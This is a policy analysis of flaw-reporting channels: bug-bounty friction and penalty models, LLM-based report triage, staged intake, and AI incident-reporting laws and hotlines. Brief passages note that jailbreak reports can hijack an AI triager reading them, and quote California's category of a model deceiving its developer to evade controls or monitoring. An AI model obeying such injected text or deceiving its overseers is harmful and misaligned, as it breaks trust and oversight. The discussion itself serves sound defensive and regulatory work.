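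Rules against AI-written reports have quickly become outdated. In May 2025 curl began to ban anyone who sent what the team considered AI slop, and to ask every reporter whether they had used AI. In the post that Willison (2025) quotes, Stenberg wrote that the team had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. Within about a year, AI had played some part in every report curl received, including the valid ones. Immunefi tells newcomers that it treats ChatGPT reports as spam and bans their senders instantly. A strict version of that rule would have excluded everyone who reported to curl in 2026. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, has warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright, according to Computing. Banning people for sending worthless reports, whatever tool they used, doesn't exclude anyone just for using AI.

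### When friction drives researchers away

Oyama and colleagues ask whether such rules benefit the company that receives the reports. They use "friction" to mean any burden the rules impose on a researcher, whether in time, money or privacy. Their model extends one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds one first earns a bounty and some reputation, but if an attacker finds it first, the attacker exploits it and the company suffers a breach.

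The company first posts its bounty. Researchers then join for as long as the payoff they expect is at least as large as the friction. Every newcomer adds a rival for the same prizes, so the expected payoff falls until the last person to join only breaks even:

π(n*) = c

Here π(n) is each researcher's expected reward minus the cost of searching when n people take part, c is the friction, and n* is the number who end up taking part. Finally, researchers and attackers choose how hard to search. If the friction rises, researchers leave until the payoff for those who remain is high enough to cover it. Attackers don't submit reports, so the friction doesn't affect them and none leave.

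The company's cost has three parts:

cost = breach damage + bounties + β × total search effort

The last part is the cost of triage, which Oyama and colleagues assume is proportional to how much the researchers search. The triage burden, β (beta), is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of search effort produces.

The base case has ten attackers, and friction rises from 0.1285 to 0.175. The table gives the results in the model's own units. The split between damage and bounties follows from the published success rates.

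| | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Total search effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Breach damage | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Bounties | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Cost before triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |

Each remaining researcher searches about 17% harder, but total effort falls by 60%. Attackers face less competition, so breach damage rises by more than the company saves on bounties, leaving the company worse off by about 1.18 before triage costs. However, it saves the triage costs on 5.57 units of search effort. The two effects cancel out when β, the triage cost per unit of effort, is 1.18/5.57, or about 0.211, so friction benefits the company only when β is above that level.

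Researchers as a group find fewer flaws, but a platform could easily miss this. Each remaining researcher's chance of being first to a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so success rates and average earnings improve.

Companies with more to lose from a breach suffer more from friction. If the loss from a breach is 10 units instead of 30, the threshold falls to 0.118. If the loss is 100, the threshold is 0.849, but this figure isn't directly comparable because the higher friction drives out every researcher at that setting.

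These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In a second version, the company resets its bounty to the best level after the rules change. With β at 0.20, it raises the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7 and keeps 6.3 of its 15 researchers, but its total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. In the base case, friction is not profitable for this company at any triage burden. Lowering the bounty also reduces the number of reports and saves money, whereas friction makes every researcher more expensive to attract. Once β passes about 0.30, the best bounty attracts nobody and friction makes no difference.

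Curl's record suggests that companies have less control over their workload than the case of this second company assumes. Reports to curl increased after it stopped paying bounties, so lowering a bounty may not reduce the volume. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the recent surge followed the arrival of AI tools, not a change in bounties.

The numbers in the model are invented, partly to match the examples in the earlier model. Oyama and colleagues found a threshold in all 14 sets of numbers they tried, but its value varied a lot. In the base case, attackers stand to gain about three times as much as researchers and reach most flaws first. If attackers instead reach only 5% to 50% of the flaws first, the threshold drops to between 0.03 and 0.20. A company with a triage burden of 0.20 would then gain from the friction or break even, instead of losing slightly.

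A more serious limit is that the model includes no low-quality reports. Every report comes from a skilled researcher's search, and all take the same effort to process. Platforms introduced these rules to deter spam, so the model leaves out their main benefit and probably makes friction look worse than it is.

The model may also overstate how much attackers gain when researchers leave. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which a second party found less than 1% of vulnerabilities within 90 days, but about 40% within 14 years. If researchers and attackers mostly find different flaws, losing researchers helps attackers less. With harmful medical advice, researchers are not racing attackers, and the harm continues until someone reports the flaw and the developer acts.

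Oyama and colleagues also offer companies a test that doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Attackers can gain at most the flaws that researchers no longer report. A rule is therefore worthwhile if it saves more on triage and bounties than the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the cost of a breach. Suppose a rule saves $200,000 a year and the company receives four fewer severe reports. If a breach costs less than $50,000, the rule is worthwhile. If it costs more, the test is inconclusive. For most large companies a breach costs far more than that, so the test will seldom be conclusive.

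### Making invalid reports expensive

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) includes invalid reports in its model. Researchers in the model find possible vulnerabilities, only some of which are real, and can spend time checking them before submission. If the company has no rule against invalid reports, researchers never check, because a valid report pays the same whether or not it was checked and an invalid one carries no penalty.

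An accuracy threshold, like the one at Node.js, can lead researchers to check more of their findings before reporting them. Suppose a researcher has 100 possible vulnerabilities, 20 of them real, and at least half of her reports must be valid. She can check 75, discard the 60 false ones, and send the 15 confirmed ones along with the 25 she hasn't checked. The company gets the same 20 real vulnerabilities in 40 reports instead of 100. But the checking lowers her hourly pay, so she may search less and find fewer real vulnerabilities.

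Laszka and colleagues compare this threshold with a cap on the number of reports and a monetary deduction for each invalid report. In their example, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, reviewing a report costs 1, and a fifth of discoveries are real. When all researchers are equally good at checking, the best threshold raises the company's net benefit by 70%, the best deduction by 69% and the best cap by 55%. When some researchers are worse at checking, and the company can also adjust its bounty, the gains are 31% for the threshold, 52% for the deduction and 13% for the cap.

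The deduction works best when researchers differ in how well they check their reports, because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile. A single threshold for everyone makes the poor checkers either spend too long on checking or leave. Caps are the hardest to set, because a cap that is slightly too low discourages searching and one that is too high has no effect. Any of these rules can deter researchers if the bounty is too low.

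A deposit that reporters lose when a report is invalid works like the deduction. Cantina's refunds weaken the incentive to check, but they protect reporters who make honest mistakes.

HackerOne's experience gives some support to thresholds and caps. Before it began a campaign against noise in 2015, 54% of submissions were invalid. By 2016, after it had introduced both tools, it reported that about 25% were. Those percentages don't show how many valid reports it lost. A programme that starts with 100 reports, 46 of them valid, could get to about 25% invalid by receiving 61 reports, including all 46 valid ones, or by receiving 40 reports, only 30 of them valid.

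Laszka and colleagues' numbers are invented too, and their model has no attackers, so it doesn't count the breaches that follow when researchers leave. But it does show why it matters which reports a rule burdens. The friction in Oyama and colleagues' model falls on everyone who takes part, whether or not their reports are valid, while a deduction falls only on people who send invalid reports. The deduction is better where an operator can choose between them. But both models describe people who search for flaws to gain money or reputation, and leave out someone who comes across one flaw by accident and reports it without expecting a reward.

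### Automated triage

Software can save reviewers' time by discarding worthless reports. It would deter no one if it discarded only those, but real filters also discard some valid reports and pass some invalid ones. Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, and a filter passes 95% of the valid reports and 10% of the invalid ones. Reviewers then have about 143 reports to read, a third of them valid, and the filter has discarded 2 or 3 valid reports.

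This is a very good trade-off for a saturated channel. A team that has time to read only 143 of the original 1,000 reports will find about 7 of the 50 valid ones if it picks at random, and 47 or 48 if it uses the filter.

The models that Zheng and colleagues tested on public HackerOne reports fell well short of this. The researchers asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek to judge from each report's text whether it was valid, and trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa, on past verdicts. They also gave GPT-5 three similar past reports for each new one, with an explanation of why reviewers had rejected any that were invalid. The table applies the measured error rates to the same 1,000 reports.

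| Filter | Valid reports passed (of 50) | Invalid reports passed (of 950) | Valid reports found by a team that can read 143 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 7 |
| Hypothetical filter | 47 or 48 | 95 | 47 or 48 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 689 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 42 | 533 | 11 |
| RoBERTa, trained on past verdicts | 48 | 546 | 12 |
| GPT-5 with similar past reports | 45 | 137 | 35 |

GPT-5 alone was hardly better than picking reports at random. Giving it past examples cut the number of invalid reports it passed by about four fifths, though it still rejected about one in nine valid reports. Adding the company's list of eligible products made the results worse, and GPT-5 then rejected about a fifth of the valid reports.

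The result with past examples comes only from reports about leaked information, the most common category in the data. A filter that relies on similar cases may also do badly on new kinds of flaws, which are often the ones a developer most needs to hear about. Most of the public reports were valid, unlike those in a typical inbox, so the error rates may be different there.

A filter trained on past verdicts may also copy reviewers' apparent preference for reporters with high reputations. Among the reports that Zheng and colleagues' trained model rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation reporters. If part of that gap is bias, a Signal threshold would make the bias worse, because reviewers' verdicts would determine who can submit again.

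Newer systems give the AI much more information. An engineer at Splunk built one that includes details of the company's products, common false alarms and evidence rules, and says it reached a proposed verdict up to 20 times faster than a person. At that speed, a report that used to take two or three hours would take under ten minutes, plus the time a person needs to review the result. Two AI reviewers check code independently, and the system stops if they disagree or the evidence is incomplete. It rejects a report as a duplicate or a false alarm only if it has positive proof.

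After hundreds of test runs over two months, the Splunk engineer no longer saw the kinds of error he had found earlier. He gives no error rate, and argues that a claim such as "99% confidence" means little without a defined set of cases with known answers. He is right, but without an error rate outsiders can't compare his system with the ones Zheng and colleagues tested. HackerOne also sells automated validation, but Computing gives no accuracy figures for it.

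All these results concern software vulnerabilities. For AI flaws, software can easily rerun a reported prompt, but it may judge the answers poorly, as the scoring tools at DEF CON did. A jailbreak report also contains text written to make a language model break its rules, and a language model would be reading it. Splunk's system treats everything in a report as untrusted evidence and never as an instruction. A developer would need at least that protection, and should test whether it holds against the jailbreaks people send.

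### Silence or an unread queue

People who want AI flaw reporting to be easier worry most about flaws that nobody reports. A developer can return to an unread report, search it or notice that ten others describe the same problem, but it can't do any of this if the finder gave up at the form, and it can't count the reports it missed. Many people who encounter harmful AI behaviour are patients, parents or students, with no exploit to show and no HackerOne account. Rules designed for bounty hunters would exclude almost all of them, and they may be the only people who see certain harms.

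Programme operators worry about unread reports, which protect no one and may keep their senders quiet in the belief that the company is dealing with the problem. Large numbers of weak reports delay the serious ones and wear out the people who judge them, many of whom are volunteers in open-source projects. GitHub presents its stricter rules as an alternative to shutting down, as some programmes have done. Strict rules still let some people report flaws, which was not possible through curl's channel while it was closed in July 2026.

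Which concern should take priority depends largely on how many reports the team can review. Suppose 1,000 people would send a report if a channel asked for no evidence, and 50 of the reports would be valid. If the channel requires a demonstration, 60% of the people with valid reports and 10% of the others still submit, so 125 reports arrive, 30 of them valid. A team that can review 200 reports would find about 10 valid ones without the requirement and 30 with it. A team that can review all 1,000 would find 50 without it. The requirement increases the number of valid reports found only if the team can review fewer than 600.

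This count gives every valid report equal weight. If the 20 missing ones include the most dangerous flaws, the requirement could be a mistake even for a busy team. Advocates of easier reporting have good reason to suspect this is true of AI, since the worst flaws can be the hardest to demonstrate safely. But a team can't find those reports if it has no time to read its queue.

### A short form first, evidence later

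One possible compromise is to accept a brief report from anyone, have someone skim it, and only then ask for evidence. The DEF CON judges used similar quick checks before full reviews. FLARE-AI's form also adds questions based on earlier answers, but before anyone has read the report.

In the same example, suppose reviewers spend three minutes on each of the 1,000 short reports, or 50 hours in total. They ask everyone for a demonstration, and the same 125 people supply one. From the remaining 875 reports, they pick the 50 that would be most serious if true and spend two hours investigating each one themselves. Suppose 10 of the 50 turn out to be valid. A full review of any other report takes an hour.

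| Intake | Hours of work | Valid reports found | Hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence required | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Demonstration required at the start | 125 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Short form, then evidence | 275 | 40 | 6.9 |

The staged process finds 10 more valid reports than the strict one, and each additional report takes 15 extra hours. That time is well spent if the reports are serious, and reviewers chose them because they looked serious. A team with only 200 hours could glance at every report, review the 125 demonstrations and investigate about 12 of the others, which would add two or three valid reports to the 30.

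The short form's advantage depends on reviewers being able to spot a potentially serious report in three minutes, which is harder when AI can make any report sound serious. A short form will also attract more reports. Another 950 invalid ones would add about 143 hours of work, nearly a third of it spent on the first look. If the team doesn't have time for even the first look at each report, the short form only creates another unread queue, and it would be better to require evidence at the start.

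Software could do part of the first reading. Its mistakes would matter much less if it only decided which reporters must supply more evidence, because someone with a valid report would get a request they could answer instead of a rejection. The team would still need to read a random sample of the reports whose senders never replied.

Reviewers also need to decide who should produce the evidence. They can reasonably ask a bounty hunter for a script that demonstrates the flaw. If someone reports a leaked key, the company can test it itself. For weapon instructions or illegal images, the reporter should describe what happened and leave the testing to people with the authority and training to do it. A parent reporting harmful advice might only need to give the date and account so that staff can find the conversation. Making these exceptions takes staff time, but a general demand for proof does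 the most damage in these cases.

A staged process therefore serves both sides only when the developer pays people to do the first reading. A developer could test the value of that reading by waiving its evidence rule for a random tenth of newcomers and assessing everything they send. If this group had a higher rate of serious findings per newcomer than the rest, the rule would be keeping such findings out, and the developer could compare their value with the extra hours of review.

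## Incident hotlines and legally required reports

People who report to bug bounties choose to look for flaws and hope for a reward. Companies report to a government agency because the law requires it and they may be fined if they don't. Members of the public report to the agency because something has alarmed them, and one news story can prompt many reports about the same event. When the agency receives too many reports, it has no reward it can cut to reduce them, and it can't turn away those the law requires.

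An agency that receives incident reports usually can't repair the AI system itself. Its staff can investigate, issue a warning or send the report to someone else, so even a report they assess quickly may wait in a developer's queue. Under California's law, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list doesn't include other developers whose models may have the same fault.

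Urgent and routine reports may also arrive through the same channel. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a single portal where developers and the public report incidents, and where developers also submit periodic summaries of their risk assessments.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Four sets of rules matter most for developers of advanced AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how signatories can meet a legal duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable models.

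| Rules | Recipient | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same danger | January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the type of system |
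| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious security breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | Underlying duty since August 2025 |

Under both American laws, the 24-hour report goes to a police or public safety agency with authority over the danger, so the most urgent cases don't depend on how quickly someone reads the portal. New York developers must still send the new office a report within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

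The two states define a reportable event narrowly. The text of the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
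- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

California would not require a developer to report a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, but under the EU code the developer should report it within five days. Most jailbreaks also fall outside the state laws. A frontier developer might go years without having to send California an incident report, and most reports from the public will probably be out of scope.

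The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first on the natural reading. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by delaying its determination that an incident has occurred.

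Short deadlines produce more paperwork per incident because companies have to report before they know what happened. Both state laws let developers file amended reports. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that stayed open for three months could therefore produce four or five submissions to the AI Office, plus separate reports to California and New York. Each state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, but New York still requires the developer to send its office a copy of any incident report filed under that rule.

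### When Article 73 applies

The European Commission's *AI Act* page on serious incidents originally gave August 2026 as the start of the Article 73 reporting duty. It also offered draft guidance and a reporting template, which companies could comment on until 7 November 2025. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have since made the start date less clear.

The amendments postpone the main obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed obligations are in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

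Article 73 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to systems in one group of those regulated products. However, the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part of Chapter III. It's hard to see how a provider could have to report on a high-risk system before that definition takes effect, and the authorities may have to settle this. For recruitment software and other Annex III uses, December 2027 is the safer date to expect regular reports.

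National authorities will therefore receive few reports at first, which gives them time to hire and train people. Once the duty applies in full, they will receive reports from far more companies than the two American offices do. The Act also requires an authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification, while neither American law sets a time limit for reviewing a report.

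### Staff, budgets and missing counts

California's governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to set up the channels that SB 53 requires. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the request for a hearing on 5 March, with a staff recommendation to leave the decision open. For comparison, another new law, on evacuating household pets in emergencies, would get three positions, and the whole agency would have 1,914.

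The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. It had also requested eight positions in 2025, when it expected its work to include setting up the reporting channel and reviewing incident reports, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Its request did not change after late amendments gave the intake work to the Office of Emergency Services. Because the amendments came late, the legislature's estimates left out that office's costs.

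Two people may be enough to review the incidents that developers must report, but other material could take up much of their time. Suppose they have 3,200 working hours a year between them. If ten large developers each send a risk summary every quarter and each summary takes two days to read, that is 640 hours. If a frightening news story prompts 5,000 members of the public to write in, spending ten minutes on each message takes another 833 hours. Together, the summaries and messages would take up 46% of the reviewers' working hours.

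Under SB 53, the office "shall" review reports from frontier developers and "may" review those from the public. New York's law makes the same distinction. This works like the priority queues described earlier, except that the lower-priority reports may never be reviewed. It gives priority to the reports most likely to be in scope, but a member of the public may be the only person willing to report an incident that a developer has missed or concealed. Employees are better placed to report, because SB 53 protects those who disclose serious dangers to certain recipients, including the Attorney General.

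New York's funding is more flexible. Large developers will pay charges to cover the office's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, so the state could collect more if reports increased. No staffing figure for the office appears to be public yet.

Neither state has published how many reports it has received. California must produce an annual summary from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Each summary will cover incidents the office has reviewed since the last one, so an office could comply without revealing how many messages from the public it had left unopened. Outsiders can't count the reports themselves through records requests, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Adding three totals to the summary (reports received, reviewed and waiting) would show whether the office was keeping up, without revealing trade secrets.

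### The "crying wolf" model

Legal duties can fill a reporting channel in a way that bounties can't, because a company that faces a heavy fine for silence and no penalty for a needless report has a reason to report everything. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) studies this problem in American banks, which must tell the government about transactions that may be money laundering. It shows that high enough fines can make the reports useless.

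In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually right but never certain. The bank can report the transaction but can't convey how suspicious it looks, so the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that records 1,000 unusual events a year, of which 10 are real incidents. Its staff can examine an event for $500 and are right 90% of the time. If they examine all 1,000, they will regard 108 as suspicious, including 9 of the real incidents, and 892 as harmless, including the tenth. Filing a report costs $1,000, and the authority would discover half of all unreported incidents.

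The developer will report a harmless-looking event if the fine it expects for silence is larger than the cost of filing:

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

Here β₀ is the chance that a harmless-looking event is a real incident (1 in 892), I₀ is the chance that the authority discovers an unreported incident (one half), F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing. The two sides are equal when F is about $1.8 million. If the fine is higher, the developer's cheapest choice is to report all 1,000 events.

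A fine can also be too low. The developer will examine events only if this saves it enough in fines:

α × δ × I₀ × F ≥ p₁ × c + m

In this condition, α is the share of events that are real incidents (1%), δ is the accuracy of the staff (90%), p₁ is the share of events that look suspicious (10.8%) and m is the cost of examining one. The fine must be at least $135,000. The table compares a fine below that minimum with New York's maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

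| Fine | Cheapest choice for the developer | Reports | Real incidents among them | Real incidents found if the authority investigates 108 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Examine nothing and report nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million | Examine all events and report the suspicious ones | 108 | 9 | 9 |
| $3 million | Report everything | 1,000 | 10 | About 1 |

At $3 million, the authority receives one more report of a real incident than at $1 million, but it can't tell which reports matter. In Takáts's model, reporting everything leads to exactly as many prosecutions as reporting nothing, and it leaves society worse off because the bank still pays to examine and file the reports.

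If the developer could file a report for $50, perhaps because an AI system drafted it, no fine would produce selective reports. The fine would have to be at least $112,000 to make examining events worthwhile, but anything above $89,000 would make the developer report them all. Takáts's remedy is a fee for each report, so that the sender pays for some of the harm of diluting the others. A fee of $950 would restore the original balance in this example. Unlike with Cantina's deposits, the sender pays the fee even when the report is right.

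Takáts also found that the best fine for failing to report falls as the crime becomes more harmful. A government investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be caught, and a lower fine gives it the same incentive to report. But lawmakers tend to set their largest fines for the worst harms.

Takáts gives suggestive evidence from the United States. Fines had risen over the previous decade, to as much as $50 million for AmSouth Bank, and banks had filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Regulators had noticed banks filing reports defensively. But prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as prosecutors prioritizing other crimes.

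A later study of Italian banks suggests otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than national trends. However, it measured the effect of inspections rather than fines, and an inspector can teach a bank's staff what a useful report contains.

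### How far the model fits AI incidents

SB 53 has two features required for Takáts's model to apply. Its form covers only the date, a short statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, so a developer may struggle to convey how sure it is. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, but faces no matching penalty for an honest report that proves unnecessary.

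A flood of reports from frontier developers is unlikely for other reasons too. Few companies have trained a model with 10^26 operations, so officials can call a developer to ask what a report means. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or enormous damage, which makes them easier to recognize than a suspicious bank transfer. Developers also keep logs that investigators can use to check what staff knew at the time, whereas Takáts assumes that nobody can reconstruct this later.

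The hour or so it takes to fill in a form is also only a small part of the burden of reporting, because a company that reports tells the authorities that something may have gone badly wrong and invites an investigation. The larger developers covered by the law each have revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. These companies seem more likely to file too few reports than too many.

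The fourth kind of incident is the main exception. It takes judgement to decide whether an AI deceived its developer and whether this materially raised a catastrophic risk, and a company that monitors millions of automated tasks could find many doubtful cases. New York's "reasonable belief" trigger pushes it to report them within three days. If software both detected the cases and wrote the reports, filing would take less work and the model would fit much better.

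Thousands of smaller companies may eventually owe reports to national authorities under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Many will have no lawyer who knows which incidents must be reported, so they may report doubtful cases to be safe, and an official can't phone every company that does.

### Millions of reports to the CyberTipline

The CyberTipline shows what can happen when a whole industry has a duty to report and software finds most of the cases. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it for reports of child sexual abuse material. American law requires online platforms to report such material when they become aware of it, and penalises those that knowingly fail to. NCMEC's analysts add what information they can and pass the reports to police forces around the world.

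NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that lets platforms combine related reports, such as those about one video shared by thousands of people. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. An operator that combines duplicates can therefore cut its report count sharply even if people's behavior hasn't changed.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at platforms, NCMEC and police forces for a Stanford study, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Police officers said they couldn't investigate every report they received and struggled to decide which to pursue first. Two reports could look alike even though one led nowhere and the other would have led to a child who was still being abused. Many platforms left important fields blank, or didn't mark memes as such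 when people were sharing them out of outrage or as a bad joke.

If a platform leaves blank the field for whether an employee has viewed a file, NCMEC and the police may be unable to open the file without a warrant. Filling in the field takes the platform seconds, but leaving it blank can delay an investigator by days. The Stanford researchers also found that NCMEC had difficulty improving its software, partly because technology companies could pay engineers more.

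AI made the problem of missing detail worse in 2025. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million, according to figures NCMEC gave Bloomberg. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material while screening training data for its AI models. Amazon didn't say where the files came from, so NCMEC couldn't use the reports to find offenders or victims. The company said it would rather report too much than miss a case.

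That resembles crying wolf, though it doesn't prove that fear of fines was the cause, since Amazon may have thought over-reporting was right. The case also shows that an accurate report can be useless to the recipient. A validity rate would have counted these reports as successes if the files were illegal, so a hotline also needs to measure how many reports contain enough detail to act on.

AI incident channels are unlikely to receive millions of reports soon, because their definitions are narrow and no software yet files the reports automatically. The report forms are a more useful comparison than the number of reports. A developer could easily fill in compulsory fields for the model, version, time and account, but of these, California's four questions cover only the date.

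### Two-stage screening and staged deadlines

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976, handles a large volume of reports with a fairly small staff. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it about 100,000 confidential reports a year on mistakes and hazards. In return, the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person responsible reported them within ten days. Reporting therefore protects people from punishment, whereas banks in Takáts's model report only because staying silent is risky.

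Two analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) screen each report within three working days of receiving it. They look first for hazards that need an immediate alert, such as a confusing runway sign, so that these don't have to wait for the full analysis of earlier reports. They also decide how much further work to do on each report. ASRS then combines reports of the same event and fully analyses only some of the rest.

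If two analysts each spend five minutes on every report, screening 100,000 reports a year takes the full-time work of eight or nine people. Over 250 working days, 400 reports arrive each day, and reading each one twice takes about 67 hours. Full analysis requires additional staff.

ASRS can work this quickly partly because its analysts look for patterns and warnings, and don't need to reproduce an event or decide who was at fault. They are also experienced aviation professionals reading about familiar equipment. An AI hotline would receive reports on fields ranging from medicine to computer security, so a first reader would recognise fewer of the serious ones. The first stage is still worth copying for public reports that an office "may" review, because spending five minutes on each is much better than leaving them unopened.

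Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

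The early warning can be short, so the recipients hear about an attack while there is still time to warn others. However, each case produces at least three submissions that someone has to match up. The law limits the load by covering only vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, a small fraction of those in public catalogues such as the National Vulnerability Database. No intake or response figures for the first months appear to be public. Once published, they will be the best available guide to how European authorities cope with urgent technical reports from thousands of companies.

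### Late reports without a full queue

A late report doesn't prove that a channel is saturated. OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about access to a Medicare portal in 2026, but no one has shown that a full queue of reports caused the delay.

Before an authority can act on an event, the company has to notice it, decide that it must be reported, and send the report, and an official has to read it. Each step can cause delay, but only the time spent waiting for staff to judge or read a report is a queue in the sense used here. If a company's lawyers argue for three weeks over whether to notify a government, the company may have no backlog, and more triage staff wouldn't get the report sent sooner.

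To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the dates when the company first had evidence of the event, recognised it, decided to report it and sent the report. The number of other cases the same staff were handling would also help. Without those records, the Medicare case is evidence of slow reporting, but not of what caused the delay.

The American state laws might not have prevented such a delay either. If unauthorised access to a health portal injured nobody, it would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless a model also deceived its developer in the way the laws describe.

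### Databases that collect incidents from the news

Incident databases avoid some of these delays because they don't depend on the company. They learn of most events from published articles, and anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a link to one. Its editors check whether the article describes an AI system causing harm or nearly causing it. If so, they open a new entry or add the article to an existing one. Twenty articles about one event become one incident with twenty sources, but an editor still has to recognise that they describe the same event.

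AIID's website lists submissions that are waiting for an editor, so part of its backlog is public. The list doesn't show how many incidents were never submitted. Human editing limits how quickly the database can grow, so the number of incidents added in a month may partly reflect how much time the editors had.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to scan the news for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. One entry, *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs*, covers the flood of worthless vulnerability reports at curl and elsewhere. AI wrote the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident, and the entry labels both as AI-generated. The entry classifies the harm as economic and lists businesses and workers as those affected.

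The explanation is reasonable. According to it, the reports had already caused harm by wasting developers' time and leading some organisations to suspend their programmes. But the summary describes curl as a company, when it is an open-source project run largely by part-timers. This is a small mistake that an editor who knew the field would probably have caught, and one entry isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

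Automated reading avoids a backlog of unread articles but risks publishing mistakes. Which is worse depends on how the data is used. Someone looking for trends across thousands of events can tolerate some wrong labels, but a regulator deciding whether to investigate a company can't. Neither operator appears to publish its error rate regularly, though an outsider could estimate it by having two people independently check a few hundred random entries.

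Both databases also miss incidents that journalists don't cover. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice in private may never make the news, and a company has little reason to publicise its own near misses. A hotline is most useful for these cases, provided someone reads the reports.
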